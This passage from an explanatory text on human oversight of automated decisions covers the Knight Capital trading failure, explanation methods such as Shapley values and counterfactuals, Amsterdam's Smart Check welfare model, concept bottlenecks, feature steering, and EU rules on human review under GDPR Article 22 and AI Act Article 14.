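- In **trivial monitoring**, the program asks no real questions. The input alone determines the output, and the person can only let the process finish or halt it. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, one that has an output for every input without the person's help.
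- In **endpoint action**, the program asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns one problem into a single question for the oracle and returns the reply unchanged.
- In **involved interaction**, the program asks more than one real question and works on the answers in between. There may be no limit on the number of questions. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

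When a route planner proposes one route and the driver accepts or rejects it, that is trivial monitoring. If the planner offers several routes and she picks one, that is endpoint action. In an involved interaction, she and the planner settle the destination, the stops and the type of road one at a time, and each choice affects what the planner calculates next.

On this scheme, versions A and B of the reviewers' step both look like trivial monitoring, because the reviewer can only allow the stop or prevent it. The formal classes therefore leave out the difference that matters most when a reviewer is ill. Unlike the default action, though, they do show whether she can contribute her own knowledge. The interaction would be classed as involved if she could correct the address count, see the new score and then choose between a full payment, a partial payment and a request for documents.

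The classification depends on what the analyst counts as an output. A claimant would say that "payment continues" is a result just as "payment stops" is, and if both count, the reviewer's choice is an endpoint action. The theory also doesn't account for how much people can manage. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a route are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, but no driver could read that list. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that it is hard to prove which class a real system belongs to.

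They favour involved interaction for safety. The person learns something about what the program is doing from each real question, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But they argue that the more often person and program exchange results, the harder it inevitably becomes to say whose contribution caused a bad outcome. A single approval at the end makes it easy to name the person responsible, but leaves the calculation obscure.

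The trade-off is plausible, but it rests on an informal argument about long chains, not on a mathematical proof. Good records can also reduce the trade-off. If the benefits office logs every answer, a tracer can rerun the program with one answer changed, as she could with the inputs to claim 4471. This is harder when several answers matter only in combination, so some of the difficulty of tracing remains.

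An easy attribution of responsibility can also be wrong. After the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee at the wheel, and Chiodo and colleagues object that this shielded the company that designed the arrangement. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, nobody could be responsible for failing to respond to a 0.2-second warning, although a driver could be responsible for looking away earlier.

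### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than 460 million dollars. Its staff had full access to the system and tried to repair it while it ran, but one of their repairs made things worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, published its reconstruction of the events as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

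Knight used an automated router to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. The router split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. A function called Power Peg had once done this, and a counter stopped it when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

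In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old, defective function, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. From then on, a flag set to "yes" started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

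Staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30, when no harm had yet occurred. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the information was available but nobody detected it.

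When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from.

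The technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a reasonable guess, because the new code was the most recent change. But the old code was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag. With the new code gone, a flag set to "yes" started Power Peg there too.

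The team had causal power but too little epistemic access. The loss might have been smaller if they had been unable to change anything on the servers. Knight needed someone with clear authority to disconnect the router before anyone understood the fault, and the SEC found that Knight had no such guidance for its technology staff. This case qualifies Herrmann's criticism of stop buttons. Finer controls help once someone knows what is wrong, but until then it may be best to stop everything.

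Several of the missing controls would not have required quick thinking. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in July. A test in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. On the day, the router could have compared the orders leaving it with those entering it, and Knight could have programmed it to halt when the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It had also lost nearly 7.5 million dollars the previous October, when a desk traded on leftover test data, but it fixed only that fault. Knight agreed to pay a 12-million-dollar penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

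The benefits office could build a similar halt into version B. It normally flags about 20 claims each working day. If a fault in the records program raised that to 60, the software could suspend all automatic stops and call a manager, who wouldn't need to know the cause before the payments were safe:

```
if flags_today > 40:
    suspend_automatic_stops()
    call(fraud_manager)
```

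## Explaining and adjusting learned models

A manager can suspend automatic stops without knowing what went wrong, but a reviewer who has to decide one claim needs to know what raised its score. With the benefits office's three-input formula, she can work that out by hand. Suppose the office replaces the formula with a larger learned model that uses 200 inputs. The code for the score then shrinks to a single line:

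```
score = model.predict(claim)
```

The computer runs this line for every claimant. The age limit has its own line, and a programmer can remove the limit by deleting that line. The new model gives higher scores when a form is missing, but no single line produces this tendency. It comes from thousands of fitted numbers acting together, and its strength may depend on the other 199 inputs. Several techniques still give people something to read or change, though none gives them as much as a line of code would.

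### Dividing a score among the inputs

Suppose the new model gives a claim a score of 0.74, so the system flags it. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, which researchers call features:

```
score = base + contribution of each input
0.74  = 0.10 + 0.30 (form missing) + 0.22 (recent move) + 0.12 (short job)
```

The base is the score of a reference claim, here a typical one. The other 197 inputs have typical values and add nothing. The score is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the base and each other φ is one input's contribution.

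In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods had this form. They proposed calculating the contributions as Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide winnings among players. The calculation starts from the reference claim and switches the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time, measuring how much the score changes at each step. Because an input's effect can depend on the order of the switches, the calculation averages that effect over all possible orders.

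A reviewer can use the resulting list without knowing any mathematics. She can look for the missing form in the post room first and then check the recorded move, though the list doesn't guarantee a better decision. On claim 4471, such a list would have pointed her to the address count.

### The smallest change that alters the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different claim that would have had a different result:

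```
find the claim x' closest to x
such that score(x') < 0.70
```

If the inputs in the example act independently, supplying the missing form removes the 0.30 added for its absence and leaves 0.44, well below the threshold. The office can tell the claimant, "If we had received your form, we would not have flagged your claim." This is more useful to her than "Fraud risk: high", whatever the law requires the office to tell her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

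"Closest" depends on how the programmer measures distance. More time in her job would have given this claimant a score of 0.62, and no recent move would have given her 0.52, so either would also have kept her below the threshold. More time in the job changes the score least, but she can't go back and start the job earlier, while she can post a form today. Somebody has to specify in the program which changes are possible and how hard they are. If the office then mentions only the form, the claimant won't learn that her move counted against her too.

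Both kinds of explanation describe the model's calculation, but neither shows that the claim is fraudulent. An honest claimant whose form was lost in the post would have the same inputs, and therefore the same score, contributions and counterfactual. Supplying the form wouldn't prove honesty either, since a fraudulent claimant can also send one. To find out whether the claim is fraudulent, the reviewer needs outside evidence, such as an answer from the employer.

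### Why explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. In its interviews, 84 per cent of participants said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

One cause is that inputs can interact. Suppose that in the office's model a missing form alone adds 0.20 and a recent move alone adds 0.12, but the two together add 0.52. The short job still adds 0.12 in every case, so the claim scores 0.74 as before. Three reasonable methods then give these contributions:

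| Method | Form missing | Recent move | Short job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input alone to the reference claim | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Remove each input alone from the actual claim | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 0.64 difference between this claim's score and the reference score. They are the same as in the first example, but supplying the form would now lower the score by 0.40, to 0.34. A reviewer who subtracted the missing form's Shapley value of 0.30 would get the wrong answer. To find out what a change would do, she has to rerun the model with that change.

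The result also depends on the reference claim. The recent move adds 0.22 when the reference is a typical claim, but nothing when the reference is a set of claims from a new housing estate where everyone has just moved in. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a relevant input can seem irrelevant when the analyst picks another reference. An office could therefore hide the effect of moving house by choosing claims from the estate as the reference.

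Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only solution that meets three plausible conditions. But the proof applies only once someone has chosen how to calculate a score with some inputs left out, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. A program usually has to replace those inputs with something. If the substitute never appeared in the model's training data, the score may change because the value is unfamiliar, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026). An office that gives people attributions should therefore state the method and the substitute values along with the numbers.

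### Models with parts that people can edit

These difficulties largely disappear if the model itself is a sum:

```
total = b + f1(input 1) + f2(input 2) + ... + fn(input n)
score = 1 / (1 + exp(-total))
```

Each f is a curve or a table that depends on one input, so a person can read it on its own. The office's original formula is a simple case in which every curve is a straight line. Newer additive models can learn other shapes. For late documents, such a model might learn this:

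| Document arrived | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| On time | 0 |
| 1–7 days late | 0.3 |
| 8–30 days late | 1.9 |
| More than 30 days late | −0.6 |

The last row would puzzle a claims officer. She may remember that the office used to close very late claims without investigating them, so its old files record hardly any fraud in such claims. A manager could then ask the developer to replace −0.6 with 1.9, which would take a minute and not require refitting the model.

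The edit affects every very late claim, including those of people who were in hospital. It can also make the rest of the model less accurate, because the developer's program fitted the other tables to work with the original value of −0.6. If two inputs carry similar information, such as a postcode and a country of birth, deleting the table for one may leave much of its effect in the table for the other. The office needs to test the whole model again after any edit.

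### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried an additive model, Smart Check, on real welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports investigated the trial with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, publishing their findings in 2025. The city handed over code and documents at the first request. Because of data protection law, it ran the journalists' tests on applicants' records itself and returned only totals. It couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the differences did not change the main results.

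The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more genuine problems among those it did, without bias against vulnerable groups. It chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model, with 15 inputs. These include information about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The developers left out gender, nationality and ethnic background, though they knew other inputs might act as proxies for them.

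An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee who checked whether it needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the decision. The model therefore could not refuse anyone a benefit, but investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes.

The training data came from past investigations. More than half the applications in those files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

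For a first test, the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of how the original model treated people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
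| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but by the fourth it was harder on Dutch ones. The city chose to measure the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city's human process had a different bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

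To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data and retrained the model. It gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities that had deserved investigation, and to applications from people with non-Western nationalities that had not. It gave less weight to the rest. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse relative to others.

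The city then used the model on all new applications for about three months in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot. The Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to the remaining bias, but the model had also failed at its main task.

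Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Three months of applications is a small sample, so chance may have played a part.

The readable design could not have revealed this problem. Anyone who studied the 15 parts could see how a change in income affected the score, but not how many honest women had a combination of income, housing and past benefits that gave them a score above 0.56. To learn that, Amsterdam needed the kind of error profile that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, and it compiled one and acted on it.

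Lighthouse Reports also concludes that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another, which is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. If groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, no imperfect model can treat them equally by every measure. The city therefore had to choose a measure, but it could have sacrificed less on the others with a better model.

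The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still describes the model as better than staff at picking applications to investigate and fairer to most groups, without mentioning the pilot's results.

### Correcting a named concept

Additive models are readable only if their inputs already mean something, as income does. A single pixel of an X-ray doesn't. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, dealt with this by splitting the model in two:

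```
concepts   = g(input)       for example, "bone spur: yes"
prediction = f(concepts)    for example, severity of arthritis
```

The prediction is f(g(x)). The second part, f, receives only the concepts, which form the "bottleneck". A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that concept, and the model recalculates the severity.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.44. On the bird photographs, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

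The researchers then replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts for each knee reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A computer made the corrections by looking up values that radiologists had recorded earlier, so no radiologist took part. For the birds, the simulation assumed that people never misidentify a concept.

In one version, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues had trained that version with far more weight on predicting the final grade accurately than on predicting the concepts accurately. As a result, the number labelled "bone spur" did not correspond closely to bone spurs, and replacing it with the true value made the second half of the model less accurate.

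A milder form of this problem, called leakage, affects concept models in general. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to soft scores. A model may score "bone spur" 0.6 for one patient and 0.9 for another. Both scores mean "probably yes", but the difference can carry other information, such as the patient's age. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) measured how well each concept's score could detect the other concepts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every result was above 0.6. The result was about 0.75 for a concept the designers had left out, because the model had to pass that information through the others.

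Because of leakage, a person who corrects a mistaken concept may also remove hidden information, or may leave the mistake's effect hidden in another concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts, and lists unpredictable interventions among their other limitations.

Strict yes-or-no concepts leak less information, but in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that used them started out far less accurate and improved little after a few corrections. The paper's own method penalises surplus information during training, and its accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected, again in simulation. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that when less information bypassed the concepts, a reviewer's right corrections helped more and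 wrong ones did more harm.

A bottleneck model in the benefits office could read scanned letters and fill in concepts such as "form missing" and "moved recently". A reviewer who found the form would change "form missing" and see a new score. This is level 3 in Herrmann's scheme, correcting data for one case.

Language models need far more concepts than a knee. Madsen and colleagues describe work from 2025 by Sun and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to define concepts for narrow tasks such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Madsen's own team, at the company Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a general language model with 33,732 named concepts. Before the model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score:

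```
word's score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder
```

Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much the concept "sports" contributed to a word. The design also lets her weaken that concept without retraining the model. In the company's own tests, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

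Even an exact sum can explain little, because the unnamed concepts far outnumber the named ones. Training includes penalties meant to keep information in the named part, but they don't guarantee it. Leakage can recur too, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The sum also doesn't show how the network arrived at "sports" from the text, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

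### Turning features up and down in a language model

Most language models have no built-in named concepts. At each step they compute long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number is usually involved in many unrelated topics. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. These features are patterns inside the network, not inputs to it as in feature attribution. Another language model usually names each feature based on the texts that activate it.

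To steer the model, an engineer adds more of a feature, or takes some away:

```
new activations = old activations + amount × feature's pattern
```

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods on two small open models from Google. The aim was to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. The test covered 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is zero if any of them is zero.

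| Method | What it changes | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The written instructions | 0.894 |
| LoRA | A small set of extra fitted numbers | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a pattern learned from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a feature found without labels | 0.165 |

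Prompting, the only method here that a non-specialist can use, did best by a wide margin. The autoencoders were also poor at recognising whether a text contained a concept. They scored 0.695, where 0.5 is chance, while a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

With every method that altered activations, the model followed the request less as the steering grew stronger. In some layers, steering too strongly also made the concept fade from the answers again.

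Wu and colleagues partly blamed the autoencoders' poor result on the automatic names, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to tags people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned each feature's strength separately. On several of the sites' topics, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but overall they still did worse than prompting.

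This restores confidence in the features more than in the method. Wu and colleagues chose their list of concepts beforehand, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches from each site. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore showed that some features do what their names suggest, but not that an engineer can find one for whatever she needs to change. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for everyday products.

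A feature with a sensible name may also have little effect. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a model that handles pictures and text, and found that about 20 per cent of the autoencoder's features were easy to interpret but hardly affected the output. Madsen and colleagues, who propose a rival design, cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

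Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to summarise letters, and its summaries keep bringing up claimants' nationality. An engineer could look for a "nationality" feature and turn it down. On this evidence, the manager should first try adding "Do not mention nationality" to the instructions and check a sample of summaries. The evidence is indirect, because both tests measured how well a method adds a topic, whereas the office wants to remove one. Wu and colleagues note that people can get round prompts with cleverly worded text. The model may also still use nationality without mentioning it.

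### Who chooses and names the concepts

The knee concepts came from radiologists, who already use bone spurs and joint narrowing to define the severity of arthritis. No profession has an agreed list of signs that make a welfare claim suspicious, so someone in or near the benefits office would have to write one. For such cases, Koh and colleagues mention asking ordinary people to compare pairs of examples and propose what distinguishes them. The office could ask reviewers and former claimants to compare claims it had flagged correctly with claims it had flagged wrongly. Staff would then have to label the old files for every concept on the list, which takes time and makes it hard to add concepts later.

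Developers of language models mostly use other language models for this work. For Steerling-8B, a model from the company Mistral attached about 500 million descriptive tags to passages of text, a program grouped similar tags, and the same Mistral model named the groups. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the resulting concepts and medicine for 8 per cent, because the list reflects the training texts rather than what anyone thinks users need to control. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), one OpenAI model wrote the 100 test concepts and a smaller OpenAI model judged whether steering towards them had worked.

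Machines can write good names for concepts. Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate several possible names without knowing who wrote each. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and similar but wrong names 2.72. Eight people rated names for 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of the whole list. In an earlier round, participants judged 17 per cent of the word lists they saw to be incoherent. The study also compared names with words, so it doesn't establish that the number inside the trained model means what its name suggests.

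A concept's name can fit the evidence well and still be a bad choice for the person it describes. If the benefits office's model has a concept called "form missing", a claimant can disprove it by producing the form. If the developer calls the same number "evasive", the claimant has no document that would disprove it, and a reviewer may feel that he is judging her character. The choice of concepts also limits what anyone can correct later. If the list has no concept for an address that a clerk respelled, a reviewer who knows about the respelling cannot record it.

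## Where the law places the human decision

Unless someone is required to tell a claimant that the system counted "form missing" against her, she may never get the chance to disprove it. Even if she disproves it, she needs someone who can change the result. If the benefits office is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions made by any kind of computer processing of personal data. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for AI systems.

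### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

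The law therefore provides for a person to be involved at two points. Someone can take part before the decision takes effect, so that it is no longer "solely" automated. If the decision is solely automated but permitted by an exception, someone must be available afterwards to hear an objection.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has made it harder for an organisation to use the word "solely" as a way out by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

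The court tested the score against the three conditions in Article 22. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the court found the term broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score significantly affected OQ because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it.

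The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The benefits claimant with the misspelt street name had the same trouble when several organisations each knew one part of her case.

After this ruling, a score that in practice settles the matter falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the decision. But the court did not define "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. A lender that approved half of its low-scoring applicants might get a different ruling. The court also left the German judges to decide whether a national law authorised the scoring, which they seriously doubted.

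The benefits office runs its own model, so its claimants know whom to ask, and the argument about a gap in protection is weaker here. The rest of the reasoning still applies. Suppose the office required reviewers to sign off on every stopped payment, and they confirmed 390 of the month's 400 flags. Only 80 flagged claims are fraudulent, so at least 310 confirmations would be wrong, and a court could reasonably infer that the reviewers were following the score. The same rate of agreement would be much weaker evidence if nearly all the flags were correct, because a careful reviewer would then confirm nearly all of them.

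### What the organisation has to explain

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

A phone company refused a contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency sent nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

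CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that the agency disclose at least her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The court derived the right from its purpose, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

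An explanation therefore has to be short and clear enough to use. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and that an organisation cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

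For claim 4471, the office might consider three replies:

| What the office writes | Likely result under the ruling |
|---|---|
| The line `score = 1 / (1 + exp(-total))` and the four fitted numbers | Not enough, because most claimants couldn't understand it |
| "Our system weighs several factors about your claim" | Not enough, because it doesn't identify the data |
| "We counted three address changes, one late document and one employer. With two address changes, we would not have flagged your claim" | Probably enough |

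The third reply would let the claimant notice that she had moved only twice. It is also the least technical of the three true replies.

The word "actually" in the ruling may be a problem for offices with larger models. The court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its real assessment of CK was bad when the information it had sent her looked good. An office could face a similar demand if it sends claimants an approximate explanation, such as a list of contributions calculated from a convenient reference claim, that doesn't match what the model did. The court did not discuss these techniques, so it is not yet clear how accurate an approximation must be.

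Both credit agencies had invoked trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that an organisation making this claim must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that CK's expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot decide the question in advance. The authority or court may still let a company keep its formula secret in a particular case.

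The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If the benefits office gives its reviewers real influence over its decisions, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant loses her clearest basis for demanding an explanation. She can still ask for the data the office holds about her, which would include the three address changes, but she would have to guess that they affected the decision. The AI Act offers a further right in some of these cases.

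### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act divides duties between "providers", who develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, and "deployers", who use it. An office that builds and uses its own model is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them.

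*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the definition of an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A model fitted to old files is the typical case. Robodebt's income averaging would probably not qualify, because people had written out its rules in full, although it harmed far more people than most learned models have. Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between learned models and rules written by people.

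The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A manager who carefully chooses a threshold but never looks at the system again would not meet this requirement.

The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a reviewer treating a fraud score as proof of guilt.

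Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean in the benefits office |
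|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Reviewers know that four flags in five are wrong |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output | The training warns them, and the screen does not say "Fraud risk: high" |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Reviewers know that 0.83 is not an 83 per cent chance of fraud |
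| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The "clear" button works |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A manager can suspend automatic stops while payments continue |

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

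Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires a person to act before the consequence takes effect. For every other high-risk system, the article requires that someone be able to override the output, but does not specify what should happen if that person does nothing. The benefits office could therefore satisfy Article 14 with its 48-hour veto window and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR whenever a payment stops without anyone having opened the file.

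Clause (b) is unusual because it requires providers to help overseers stay aware of a weakness in their own thinking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the benefits office, for example, the supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the office decides whether a reviewer has 42 minutes or 6 for each claim.

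Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, and the assessment must describe how humans will oversee it.

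Article 26 describes the qualities the human reviewer needs, so McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is only partly fair in complaining that nobody specifies how to comply or "who exactly the person is". But the article sets no minimum time per case and no rank, so an office could satisfy its wording on paper by giving a junior reviewer a training certificate and a job description.

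Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to have the deployer of a high-risk system explain what role the system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system. It applies when a decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also applies when a person made the final decision. It is available only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

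### Dates, standards and a proposed change

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and 12 months for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

| Rule | Date of application |
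|---|---|
| GDPR, including Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (right to an explanation) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk rules, for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

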